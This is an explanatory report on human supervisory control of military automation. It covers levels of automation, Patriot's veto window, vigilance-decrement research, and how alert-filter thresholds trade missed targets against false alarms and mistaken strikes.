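# Supervisory control in military human-machine teams: filtered alerts, many platforms, overload and loss of skill

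## Supervisory control and how it differs from watching

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for automated systems, checks on them and intervenes when needed, while the systems do the moment-to-moment work. The idea dates from the 1960s, and engineers have since applied it to power plants, aircraft, spacecraft and factory robots. Armed forces increasingly depend on it because their missiles, radars and uncrewed vehicles now do much of the sensing, steering and sorting that crews once did by hand.

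An operator might spend Monday watching video from one drone, waiting for a vehicle to appear on a road that may stay empty for hours. This is observation, or continuous monitoring, in which a person has to notice a rare event unaided. On Tuesday, the same operator might direct four drones, each flying its own route, while an alert filter (software that shows the operator only data that passes a set threshold) searches all four video streams for vehicles. The operator judges each alert, sends a drone back for a closer look, redraws a route, and otherwise leaves the machines alone. Each drone is a platform, the usual word for a single uncrewed vehicle or weapon in the air, on land or at sea.

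### Sheridan's definition

Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, named supervisory control and developed much of its theory. *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control* (Sheridan, 1984) described a person who interprets events with a computer's help and gives subgoals to a computer, which then works towards them automatically. The name comes from office supervision. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), the report of a workshop for the US National Research Council, compared the operator to the head of a human staff, who gives general orders that the staff turn into detailed actions and receives summaries of the detailed information they gather.

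The workshop report defines supervisory control both strictly and broadly. Under the strict definition, the computer closes a control loop: it senses the world, acts on it, senses the result and corrects itself, with only general authorisation from the person. A drone that holds its course in a crosswind does this. The broad definition also includes a computer that turns raw data into a summarised display, or turns a command into detailed actions without immediate feedback. The drone operator's alert filter fits only the broad definition, because it comes between the operator and the video but doesn't act on the world.

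Sheridan and Hennessy concluded that a supervisor cannot know about everything that happens, because the supervisor sees and acts only through the computer and a complex system does many things at once. They therefore wanted the system to supply only the information a decision needs, in the clearest form, to call attention to conditions such as failures, and to suggest possible actions or show their likely results. This is difficult because someone must predict what a decision will need, and in war an adversary has a strong incentive to make that prediction wrong.

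### The five functions

Sheridan broke the supervisor's work into five functions, which usually follow one another in a cycle. For the operator with four drones they run roughly like this:

1. Plan: decide which roads to search, in what order, and what would justify breaking off.
2. Teach (Sheridan and Hennessy write "instruct"): enter the routes and search areas, and set the alert filter's threshold.
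3. Monitor: check that the drones and the filter are doing what the plan requires, and make small adjustments.
4. Intervene: stop one task and start another, or take over by hand, when something goes wrong.
5. Learn: use the experience of this mission to plan the next one better.

The five functions run at different speeds. Monitoring and adjusting form a loop with little delay, an intervention leads to new instructions over a longer interval, and learning feeds back into planning more slowly still. The functions also depend on one another. Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini (2010) apply them to uncrewed vehicles in *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory. They point out that the need for monitoring and intervening depends on how well the operator planned and taught.

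Monitoring is one of the five, so the supervisor still watches, but Sheridan and Hennessy described the supervisor's behaviour as "intermittent more than continuous". The operator looks at one drone, judges whether its state fits the plan, moves on to the next and comes back later, so events can happen while the operator is looking elsewhere. Sheridan's 1984 list has six entries because it separates monitoring a machine from discovering that the machine has failed or finished its task. The separation is useful because an operator can look at the right display on schedule and still miss a failure.

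Distrust can lead a supervisor to go back to watching the system. Sheridan and Hennessy warned that an operator who doubts that the system will carry out a command may spend much extra time checking its low-level functions, even if the system deserves trust.

Some military evidence that watching remains part of the job comes from Patriot, the US Army's ground-based missile-defence system, in which two members of a three-person crew supervise the automation directly. *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems* (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019) combined a literature review with interviews of 29 soldiers who operate Patriot, teach it or evaluate its crews. It lists vigilance as one of six key skills, along with decision-making, interpretation, situation awareness, operating the system and making good use of the whole crew. The list rests on expert opinion,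 and the interviews could not show how much of a shift the crews spend watching.

### Levels and stages of automation

Systems differ in how much they leave for the person to do, and the best-known way of describing this comes from undersea engineering. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed ten levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of the remote control of undersea vehicles and their manipulator arms. Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction* recounts that the levels were meant to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. The following table paraphrases a later version of the scale, reproduced by Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) in *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the Army's air-defence staff.

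| Level | What the computer does | What remains for the operator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | Find the options, choose and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose and act |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose among the few and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accept or reject it, then act |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves | Approve or withhold approval |
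| 6 | Carries out its suggestion unless the operator vetoes it within a set time | Veto in time or let it run |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Read the report afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only on request | Think of asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if its program calls for it | Rely on whatever it reports |
| 10 | Acts and ignores the operator | No part in the decision |

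In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, a chapter on the human role in networked warfare, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan place human interaction with automation at levels 2 to 6. Chen and colleagues note that at level 10 the supervisor's monitoring becomes a vigilance task, which can lead to complacency and then errors. Raising the level of automation past some point therefore turns the supervisor back into a watcher, now of a machine that acts by itself.

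Too little automation has costs as well. Cummings and colleagues list these as overloaded memory under time pressure and inconsistent results, and list the costs of too much as lost skill, lost awareness and slow takeovers. They also count complacency and boredom among the costs of too little automation, whereas Chen and colleagues link complacency to the very top of the automation scale, so the two accounts disagree about where attention suffers.

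A single number also describes a whole system poorly, because a machine may do nearly all of the sensing and none of the choosing. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens therefore divided the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each stage can have its own level of automation.

In this scheme, the drone operator's two kinds of machine automate different functions. The alert filter mainly automates analysis, at a high level. It sets aside most of the video without the operator's approval and alerts the operator only to what passes the threshold. This is analogous to level 9, though the ten levels describe decisions and actions rather than analysis. The same filter may offer no help in deciding what to do about an alert, which is level 1. A self-flying platform mainly automates carrying out actions.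 It might correct its altitude at level 7 or above but need approval to change its search area, which is level 5. Calling the whole arrangement "highly automated" gives little idea of which decisions the operator still makes.

Designers find it hard to decide how much of the analysis stage to automate. Cummings and colleagues describe two displays for matching missiles to missions. One listed the details of every missile and mission and filtered them only lightly. The other showed the information graphically, while a search algorithm narrowed the possible solutions. In preliminary results, military users generally agreed that the detailed display caused too much work, but felt that the graphical one left out detail they needed to fully understand the problem.

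Sheridan and Verplank never intended the levels as guidance for designers, according to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, although critics later faulted them for not providing any. *Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* treats any such scale as "a convenient parsing" of the many ways in which people and automation interact. More seriously, Jamieson and Skraaning agree with Kaber that models based on human information processing may not describe what operators of complex systems actually do. The levels and stages are useful for describing who does what, but they are a poor basis for predicting how well a person will do it.

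### Approval and veto

The operator's job changes a great deal between level 5 and level 6 in the table. At level 5 the computer waits for approval before it acts, which engineers call management by consent. At level 6 it acts unless the operator objects within a limited time, which they call management by exception. If the operator does nothing, perhaps because three other things need attention, the weapon fires at level 6 but not at level 5.

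Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve a launch, and an automatic mode. Cummings and colleagues report that in automatic mode the operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision, and that crews typically leave the system in this mode. Patriot's radar can also show false targets when other Patriot batteries operate nearby. They judge 15 seconds too short to deal with false targets and also establish by other means whether an aircraft is a friend or a foe. If three tracks appeared together, the operator would have five seconds for each. Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 in 2003, and Cummings and colleagues link the system's friendly-fire incidents to problems in the automatic mode.

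The argument for the veto is speed, since approval takes time that a crew under missile attack may not have. Hawley and colleagues credit Patriot with successes against ballistic missiles in both Gulf wars, in a fully automatic mode with an operator monitoring, although outside analysts have disputed the 1991 results. They consider automated help unavoidable given how fast threats now approach. They also describe an unacceptable number of attacks on friendly forces, which they blame on misclassified tracks. Using a veto is a form of watching with a deadline, because it helps only if the operator notices the error, understands it and acts in time.

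### Errors, workload and situation awareness

Researchers sort detection results into hits, misses and false alarms. For an air-defence system, flagging an incoming missile is a hit, failing to flag one is a miss, and flagging a friendly aircraft as a missile is a false alarm. Operators then judge what the software reports, and they make the same kinds of error. They can reject a false alarm, but they cannot approve an engagement against a missile that never appeared on the screen.

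Workload is the demand a task places on a person relative to what that person can supply. Four drones are a light load when quiet but may overwhelm the operator if they all raise alerts within a minute. Cummings and colleagues cite a simulation in which people supervised 8, 12 or 16 Tomahawk cruise missiles. Performance and situation awareness fell significantly at 16, at both slow and fast tempos, although the operators did no manual steering. This result is specific to that task, because the number of platforms one operator can handle, called fan-out, depends on how much attention each platform needs.

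The usual measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a task, such as an hour of directing drones, the operator rates its mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, and their own performance, effort and frustration. The score measures how the work felt, so two crews with equal scores may have missed very different numbers of targets.

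Situation awareness means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next, a definition Hawley and colleagues take from the engineer Mica Endsley. A supervisor with good situation awareness notices that one drone is low on fuel, understands that it cannot finish its route, and foresees that a road will soon go uncovered. Hawley and colleagues argue that automation does not remove the need for this awareness, and that poorly implemented automation makes it harder to maintain. Situation awareness is also hard to measure. One technique is to ask the operator questions during a simulation, but Cummings and colleagues note that the questions may disturb the task or change how people behave. Asking operators to rate their own awareness avoids that problem but reveals more about how they judge themselves than about what they know.

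### The case for deciding over watching

The argument for making people supervisors rests on the claim that they are better at deciding than at watching, provided the system leaves them the time, information and skill to decide. It starts from the vigilance decrement, the fall in detection as time spent watching grows. The conditions for deciding well matter at least as much. A 15-second veto may leave too little time, and a filter that sets aside the wrong video withholds information without anyone in the control station knowing. Operators can also lose skill more gradually as automation takes over the work that would have kept them in practice, a process called deskilling.

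Patriot soldiers seem to worry most about knowledge and information. Drzymala and colleagues asked them to rank eight problems by how much each could harm a mission, with 8 as the worst. An incomplete understanding of how the system works came first, with a mean score of 6.9. Trouble understanding and combining critical information came second, at 5.6. These scores reflect the opinions of a small group who know the work, and do not measure performance.

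The claim would be wrong if operators with enough time, information and skill still caught no more real threats, and made no fewer false identifications, than people watching the raw feed. Even if correct, it would be of little use if military systems seldom gave operators all three at once.

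## Why people miss things when they watch for long periods

The evidence that people watch poorly over long periods begins with British airborne radar crews in the Second World War. On long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, observers searched their screens for the small blips that indicated German submarines. They were well trained and had obvious reasons to try hard, but they missed more blips as a watch went on, according to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a US National Research Council book on tank crews and similar teams. The Royal Air Force asked for a study of the problem, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study it in the laboratory.

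### Mackworth's clock test

Mackworth's simulated radar display looked like a clock with a pointer that moved in single steps. Participants watched it for two hours and had to report the occasional double step. Detection fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then declined more slowly until the end. Noyes, in a short history of the subject, adds that participants took longer to report the double steps they did see.

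Many later experiments have found the same decline, the vigilance decrement. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, it is usually complete after 20 to 35 minutes, with at least half of the loss in the first 15. A review from Dalhousie University, *The vigilance decrement* (2025), reproduces curves from three laboratories that each showed observers about 30 signals an hour. The observers missed roughly 15% to 33% of signals even at the start, and about 25% to just under 50% by the end.

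Mackworth also looked for remedies. A half-hour break, a telephone call, or telling people how well they were doing reduced or removed the decrement. Shorter spells of work also helped, and amphetamines helped for a while. Urging people to be especially attentive had no effect, so discipline alone is unlikely to solve the problem.

### Effort or boredom

One explanation of the decrement is that watching is hard work. Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews defended this view in a 2008 review, and Wohleber (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, sets out the reasoning behind it. Sustained attention makes heavy demands that slowly drain a limited pool of mental resources, and detection falls because a difficult watching task needs more than is left. The rival explanation is that watching is dull, so attention drifts and the watcher is thinking about something else when the signal arrives.

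The two accounts predict opposite effects from a busier display. If boredom causes the decrement, more events on the screen should help. But in the experiments that *Vigilance and Target Detection* reviews, people detected fewer signals, detected them more slowly, and showed a steeper decrement when harmless background events came faster. This held even when experimenters kept the proportion of real signals the same. Mark Scerbo and colleagues then made the events irregular, so that watchers could no longer rest between them, and performance fell again.

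Measurements of the watchers themselves also support the effort account. Wohleber cites work by Warm's group on blood flow in the brain as evidence for depletion. In another experiment, people's reported distress rose by nearly one standard deviation after they spent an hour looking for changes on a map display.

Warm's group also produced evidence that boredom explains better than depletion does. In 2005 it found a decrement among people who spent about 32 minutes looking for threats to a simulated drone. Two years later it let participants use the mouse to destroy each threat they detected, and the decrement disappeared. The extra action added to their work, so depletion alone does not easily explain the improvement.

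Experiments with several displays are harder to interpret. Harry Jerison asked people to watch three at once and found that detection declined from the first signal. Jack Adams and colleagues had people watch between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and found little or no decline, although participants missed many signals throughout.

Both processes probably operate, in proportions that depend on the task. The best evidence for the effort account comes from fast tasks with faint signals. The boredom account seems better suited to slow tasks, such as a drone crew watching an empty road. *A Computational Cognitive Model of the Vigilance Decrement* (2025) calls resource depletion the most popular theory but "at best a qualitative and vague model". This is a serious weakness, because a theory that doesn't specify how quickly resources are depleted or restored can fit almost any result.

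### Missing a signal and declining to report it

A fall in hits can mean that the observer has become worse at telling signals from background, or that the observer has become more reluctant to report a doubtful one. Signal detection theory separates the two by also counting false alarms. It measures sensitivity as

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of real signals reported, F is the share of harmless events reported as signals, and z converts each share into a distance on the normal curve. The observer's willingness to report is a separate quantity, the criterion.

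Suppose hits fall from 85% to 75% during a watch. If false alarms stay at 5%, the observer's sensitivity (d′) has dropped from about 2.7 to 2.3. If false alarms fall from 5% to about 2.2%, d′ hasn't changed and the observer has only become more cautious. The two explanations differ by about three false alarms in every hundred harmless events, which is one reason researchers still disagree about the cause of the decline.

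The disagreement began in 1963, when Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory concluded that observers grew more cautious about reporting signals, while Jane Mackworth and Taylor concluded that they lost sensitivity. Observers in the second study responded about once every five seconds, compared with once a minute or less in the first. *Vigilance and Target Detection* accepts that sensitivity does fall, but only in very demanding tasks with hard-to-distinguish signals, fast events or a load on memory. The Dalhousie review is more sceptical, partly because false alarms are so rare in many of these studies.

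It also revives Jerison and Pickett's 1963 suggestion that the observer may have stopped looking. Someone who looks away or daydreams reports nothing for a while, so hits and false alarms both fall, and the figures can look like a mixture of caution and lost sensitivity. This may be the most important possibility for military work. A commander can make an observer less cautious by explaining the consequences of a miss, but being less cautious doesn't help an observer see a target if they aren't looking.

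### Why people miss rare targets more often

In 1969, Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun varied how rare targets were. They showed people a row of six disks every two seconds, and the target was a row with one disk slightly larger than the others. The base rate, or the share of rows that were targets, ranged from 2% to 36%. *The vigilance decrement* reports that hits and false alarms rose with the base rate. People who rarely saw a target became reluctant to report one, and this reluctance grew somewhat during the session, especially at the lower base rates.

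Reluctance to report rare targets is reasonable up to a point. When a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, an ideal observer reports a target only if the evidence favours one by at least (1 − p)/p to 1, where p is the base rate. The required ratio is only 1.8 to 1 at a base rate of 36%, but 49 to 1 at 2%. At 2%, an observer should ignore the rarity only if a miss is about 49 times as bad as a false alarm. In war a miss may well be that much worse, but a watcher who has seen nothing for three hours has learned to expect very few targets.

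Rare targets are also harder to predict in time. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that response times rise linearly with this uncertainty, and that people detect signals faster and more accurately when they come at regular intervals. People who first practise with frequent signals do better in later tests than people who first practise with rare ones, whatever the signal rate in the test. This favours training crews on busy scenarios before quiet ones.

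Even when targets were rarest in Baddeley and Colquhoun's experiment, one appeared every 100 seconds on average. A surveillance crew may wait hours for a target, and no experiment of ordinary length can reproduce that. Alert filters are attractive partly because they discard most of the empty material, so targets make up a larger share of what the operator examines.

### Supervising a quiet mission

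Automation can leave a supervisor with almost as little to do as a radar observer. *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control* (Hart, 2010) reports an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 39 people in groups of three, 30 of whom produced usable data. They were 19 to 32 years old, and 43% had military experience. Each supervised four simulated vehicles for four hours in a mock control room. The vehicles searched by themselves, and software proposed a new schedule every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on the group. The operator identified targets and approved missile launches. Only one target appeared each hour, and participants could use the internet and their phones and talk to each other.

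The required tasks took up 1.9% of the operators' time. The operators also chose to add searches and revise schedules, which raised the total to 11.4%. This total excludes time spent only monitoring, and it hardly differed between the three groups.

Hart used video recordings to classify what participants were doing. On average they spent 34% of the session attending only to the mission, 22% watching it while doing something else, such as eating, and 44% distracted from it altogether. Phones, homework, email and books accounted for most of the distraction. Undivided attention fell over the first three hours and then levelled off.

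Performance suffered less than these figures might suggest. People who paid more attention tended to score higher, but the correlation was weak (0.37) and just short of statistical significance. Those who interacted more with the system found and destroyed targets faster, but their interventions disrupted the automated tracking. People who played video games at least weekly did worse at destroying hostile targets, which Hart attributes to their being used to constant stimulation.

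Hart concluded that low workload does not necessarily lower performance, contrary to the common belief that people do worst when they have either too little or too much to do. Hart based this on a comparison with an earlier, busier experiment on the same simulator, in which sessions lasted ten minutes. The quiet four-hour missions produced both the best and the worst scores. More than a third of participants destroyed both available hostile targets, while five destroyed none. But destroying two targets in four hours is a different task from destroying five in ten minutes, and the three quiet groups had ended up equally busy. In the analysis, Hart wrote that the design "neither confirmed nor disconfirmed" a drop at low workload, which is more cautious and better supported than the thesis's conclusion.

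The eight best performers allocated their time in very different ways:

| Rank | Attending only to the mission | Watching while doing something else | Distracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% | 12% |
| 2 | 45% | 18% | 37% |
| 3 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 4 | 31% | 26% | 43% |
| 5 | 56% | 9% | 35% |
| 6 | 21% | 9% | 70% |
| 7 | 17% | 15% | 69% |
| 8 | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Average of all 30 | 34% | 22% | 44% |

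The winner, a 19-year-old student with no military experience, hardly spoke and kept her eyes on the mission. The runner-up spent about two hours in a political argument with another participant, but turned back to his screen about 42 times an hour. Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues (2013), in *Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*, describe what appears to be the same experiment and report that the runner-up finished only 1% behind the winner. They conclude that people can manage the distraction caused by boredom if they switch their attention efficiently.

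Whether switching attention works depends on how long an operator has to notice an event. The runner-up looked back about once every 86 seconds on average, which was often enough because an undiscovered target stayed on the map until someone found it. Patriot's 15-second veto window could open and close between two such glances.

The MIT laboratory then tried to induce the runner-up's habit. Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues, in *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, gave nine students two four-hour missions. Chimes in one mission prompted them to look at the screen. The chimes brought no overall benefit, and some participants found them confusing because they were already paying attention. The most distracted student scored above the average for the session with chimes, but one student's result is weak evidence that chimes help distracted operators.

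These students were distracted only 12% of the time, against 44% in Hart's experiment, although the task was very similar. They scored as less prone to boredom than the general population on a questionnaire. With so few participants, the difference in distraction could easily come from who volunteered. But it does mean that Hart's 44% shouldn't be treated as a fixed rate for people supervising quiet systems.

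Wohleber tracked the accuracy of difficult visual judgements over time, which neither MIT experiment did. The participants were 131 psychology students, who each supervised four simulated drones for two hours and received new tasks about twice a minute. In the harder of two surveillance tasks, participants checked whether software had correctly marked enemy tanks, which looked much like friendly ones, before authorising or refusing a strike. The software's recommendations were right 60% of the time for some participants and 87% for others.

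With the less reliable software, accuracy on the tank task held fairly steady for 45 minutes, fell for about an hour, and recovered sharply in the last 15 minutes. At its lowest, it was about two standard deviations below the starting level, a very large drop. The decline was milder with the more reliable software, and accuracy on the easier task, counting symbols on a map, showed little lasting loss. Supervising the software delayed the decline compared with an ordinary watching task but did not prevent it.

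The effort account does not easily explain the late recovery, since nobody had rested. Participants could see on the map that the drones were nearing the end of their routes, and Wohleber suggests that a burst of motivation made up for depleted resources. That may be right, but the boredom account predicts the same burst without depletion. Participants also rated their workload at about 36 out of 100, which is low for an exhausting task.

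### Does the laboratory exaggerate the problem?

Hancock (2013), in *In Search of Vigilance*, argues that the vigilance decrement results largely from the conditions in which people have to watch. He compares it to an iatrogenic disease, one that medical treatment causes. Someone forced to monitor a poor display for no reason of their own will sensibly adapt by giving it less attention. On this view, the display's designers are responsible and should remove the need for such monitoring.

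Some of the evidence supports Hancock. The decrement disappeared when Warm's participants could act on what they saw, and in Wohleber's study it took far longer to appear than the usual half-hour. Wohleber also notes that real operators often get breaks, which Mackworth had already found to help. But wartime radar crews missed submarines before anyone had built a laboratory version of their task, so experimenters did not create the problem. Hancock could answer that the crews were also forced to monitor a poor display. His argument is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that the decrement is a fixed human limit than to doubt that it will occur in a badly designed control station.

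*Sustaining Performance and Vigilance During Extended UAS Operations* (Kelley, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) describes an Army experiment that came closer to working conditions. In a simulator that the Army uses to train drone crews, 22 soldiers watched a map on a tablet for changed symbols and threats, for two hours at 4 events a minute and two hours at 19. In the quiet condition, accuracy fell from about 92% in the first 15 minutes to 88% in the second 15 and roughly 80% in the third, where it stayed. In the busy condition, accuracy averaged 91%. It did not decline significantly on the first day of testing but did on the second.

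The size and timing of the loss match the older laboratory results, and the loss was clearer in the quiet condition, which fits boredom better than exhaustion. The evidence is still modest, because the soldiers were not specifically drone operators, the result for the quiet condition only just reached significance, and accuracy showed no significant effect when both conditions were analysed together. Kelley and colleagues also point out that real missions are often quieter than their quiet condition. Because targets come too often in laboratory tasks, these tasks may understate how many targets people miss. They may also exaggerate the decrement by denying people breaks and variety.

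Direct evidence from operations is scarce, partly because nobody usually knows how many targets a real crew failed to see. Kelley and colleagues found few studies of when drone operators' performance begins to decline in operational settings. The available evidence mostly concerns boredom and accidents. Hart cites a study of Predator drone crews in which 92% of pilots reported moderate to total boredom and even four-hour shifts caused fatigue. A 2014 press investigation of more than 400 US military drone accidents and mishaps listed inattention among the main contributors. Neither the study nor the investigation shows how detection changes over a shift.

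Air traffic control is another comparison, because controllers also work from radar and their errors are recorded. Hart cites a study of American controllers in which a high percentage of the errors due to poor planning or lapses of attention happened when traffic was simple. This fits the idea that underload is dangerous. But controllers may spend much of their time in simple traffic, in which case many of their errors would happen then even if the risk per hour were no higher.

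## How an alert filter decides what the operator sees

An alert filter's main advantage over a human watcher is that it has no vigilance decrement, because it applies the same test to every frame of a shift. It still misses targets and raises false alarms, and someone has to choose the balance between those errors before the shift begins.

### From sensor data to a human decision

Suppose a drone films a truck parked beside a farm. Later steps can't recover anything the camera failed to record, such as a second truck under the trees. Detection software then gives the truck a score, perhaps 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 1, for how closely it resembles the military trucks in its training images. This score often isn't a probability, although it looks like one. Only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions does 0.83 mean that 83% of objects with that score are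 military trucks.

The software next compares the score with a threshold. The truck passes a threshold of 0.8, but a threshold of 0.9 would leave it in an archive that nobody may ever open. The software then ranks the objects that pass, perhaps by score or by how much the commander wants that type of target. Ranking acts as another filter when time is short, because an operator with time for 20 alerts does not reach the 21st. Finally the truck appears as an alert, such as a box on the video or a dot on a map, and the operator accepts it, rejects it or asks for another look.

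Newer systems combine many kinds of data before they produce a list. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes one that merges intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts, then gives an analyst ranked targets, each with a confidence level, its sources and an estimate of the harm to civilians. They argue that such systems "structure the decision space before the human enters it". A fictional case in Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* shows how this can happen. Algorithms flag twelve sites of unusual activity in a month, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go, and all twelve become potential targets. The algorithms detected only a change in activity, and calling a site a potential target adds a judgement about what that change means.

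### What share of the alerts is real

The share of alerts that turn out to be real is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on the base rate p and on the same two shares that measure a human observer, the hit rate H and the false-alarm rate F:

PPV = Hp / (Hp + F(1 − p))

The top line counts real alerts and the bottom line counts all alerts. Suppose the drones film 10,000 objects in a day and 10 of them are real targets, so p is 0.1%. The table compares average results for two threshold settings over many such days.

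| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 95% | 80% |
| False-alarm rate | 1% | 0.1% |
| Real targets shown | 9.5 | 8 |
| Harmless objects shown | 100 | 10 |
| Total alerts | 109 | 18 |
| Positive predictive value | 9% | 44% |
| Review time at 30 seconds an alert | 55 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Real targets never shown | 0.5 | 2 |

At a false-alarm rate of 1%, about ten in every eleven alerts are false, because harmless objects outnumber targets by 999 to 1. The high threshold saves the operator three-quarters of an hour, but two targets never reach the screen.

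Both columns could describe the same software, because the sensitivity measure d′ is about 4 in each. They differ almost entirely in their alert threshold. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while better software could reduce both. Here, lowering the threshold shows the operator 1.5 more real targets and 90 more harmless objects, or 60 more false alerts for each additional real target.

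Overall accuracy does not show this trade-off. The low threshold classifies 99.0% of the objects correctly and the high one 99.9%, but a filter that never raised an alert would also be right 99.9% of the time. Even the hit rate and false-alarm rate together can mislead without the base rate. AFCEA's *IARPA's Artificial Intelligence Analyzes Behaviors* describes a US intelligence research programme that had nearly reached its goal of detecting 75% of specified activities in video with a false-alarm rate of 2%. If those rates applied to the 10,000 objects, the operator would receive about 207 alerts, of which fewer than 4% would be real.

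The same filter can perform very differently where targets are more common. If 1,000 of the 10,000 objects were targets, the low threshold would have a positive predictive value of 91%. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), an interview with the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US planners preparing for a war in the Pacific make a similar argument. They argue that once civilian ships have had time to leave a declared zone at sea, nearly everything left in it would be hostile, so software that cannot tell one ship from another might be good enough. The argument holds only if the civilians have left and the navy knows where its own ships are. The base rate also falls as a campaign succeeds. If strikes destroy five of the ten targets in the original example, the low threshold still produces about 105 alerts a day, but fewer than 5% of them are real.

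A high positive predictive value can still leave many errors when the list is long. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites a +972 Magazine investigation into Lavender, an Israeli system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers estimated that 10% of these identifications were wrong. If so, the positive predictive value was 90%, far better than either setting in the table, but about 3,700 people were still wrongly flagged. The Israeli military disputes parts of the investigation.

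### The threshold as a decision about force

When alerts can lead to strikes, whoever sets the threshold also influences who gets killed. Suppose a careful operator approves 90% of the real targets on the screen and mistakenly approves 5% of the harmless objects. With the low threshold, the operator approves strikes on 8.6 real targets and 5 harmless objects a day. With the high threshold, the operator approves strikes on 7.2 real targets and 0.5 harmless objects. Choosing the low threshold, which happens before the operator sees any alerts, multiplies the mistaken strikes by ten without any change in the operator's accuracy or the rules of engagement.

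Whether the low threshold is worth using therefore depends on what happens after an alert. If a false alert takes only 30 seconds of an analyst's time, 60 of them may be worth reviewing to find one more missile launcher. If alerts lead to strikes at the rates above, the low threshold adds more than three hits on harmless objects for each additional real target hit. The high threshold can also lead to deaths, because a launcher that the filter leaves out may kill soldiers or civilians. The calculation also holds only if the operator judges the 109th alert as carefully as the 18th, which is doubtful because frequent false alarms change how people respond to alerts.

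US policy barely addresses this choice. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy in weapons, does not cover software that recommends targets. They recommend that one named person be accountable for each engagement in which AI generated or recommended the target, and that operators carefully review each such target at every stage. Both measures would help with false alarms, but reviewing every alert would not check the threshold or anything below it.

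Misses are also much harder to count than false alarms, because a missed target usually leaves no record. At the high threshold, the archive from one day holds nearly 10,000 objects and two real targets, or one target for every 5,000 objects. At 30 seconds per object, an analyst would need about 42 hours to check that many. Armed forces therefore have a strong incentive to estimate the hit rate from test footage with known answers, but the estimate holds only while the battlefield resembles the footage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) gives the example of software trained on European or winter images that then has to find tanks in a desert. It adds that militaries generally lack tools that detect such failures automatically.

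### Graded alerts

A yes-or-no alert makes an object that barely passes the threshold look the same to the operator as one that is almost certainly a target. In 1988 Robert Sorkin, Barry Kantowitz and Susan Kantowitz tested an alternative, the likelihood alarm display, which shows how probable the event is. Their participants did a tracking task while also judging whether a set of four numbers came from a "signal" or a "no-signal" condition. A simulated monitoring system indicated how likely a signal was, using colours or synthetic speech. The graded alerts helped people divide their attention between the tasks and did not necessarily add to their load.

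In the worked example, a graded display could use both thresholds, marking the 18 objects above the high threshold as "likely" and the 91 between the two as "possible". The operator would deal with the likely targets in 9 minutes and spend any remaining time on the others, which would take another 46. The display would still show every target that the low threshold alone would show. But fewer than 2% of the "possible" alerts are real, so a busy operator may learn to skip them, and the display would then work much like a single high threshold.

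Later experiments gave mixed results on how much graded alerts help. Christopher Wickens and Angela Colcombe reported in 2007 that student pilots who watched for conflicting air traffic did no better with three levels of alert than with two. In 2014 Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found that people trusted graded alerts more than binary ones and did better with them, both at judging the alerts and at a second task. When participants could check alerts against the raw data, checking worsened their performance on the second task with binary alerts but not with graded ones. This suggests grading is most useful when it helps a busy person choose which alerts to check. None of these experiments tested military operators judging targets.

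Graded alerts also need reliable estimates of likelihood. A laboratory experimenter can know the true odds and make the display match them, but nobody knows the odds in advance on a battlefield. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates of AI classifiers "often dubious", because the software can assign high confidence to a wrong classification. A display that marks a civilian truck as 95% likely to be a launcher may do more harm than an alert with no number.

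### The test at Fort Huachuca

Few published tests of video filters have involved working military analysts. Wilson and Patel (2015), in *Cognitive Load Assessment for Intelligence Analysts through FMV (FMV) Analytics*, describe a test the US Army ran in June 2014 at its intelligence centre at Fort Huachuca, Arizona. The Army wanted a system that would detect people, vehicles and objects in large stores of drone video, but it tested a simpler filter that rated picture quality from 1 to 14 so that analysts could leave out poor footage.

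The analysts were experienced combat soldiers. They had ten minutes to find a specific target in each of four scenarios, two with the filter and two without.

| Average result | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Videos that a search returned | 14.1 | 6.3 |
| Videos that the analyst viewed | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| Main targets found | 57% | 80% |
| Time to find a main target | 2.6 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
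| Workload index from brain activity | 0.65 | 0.65 |

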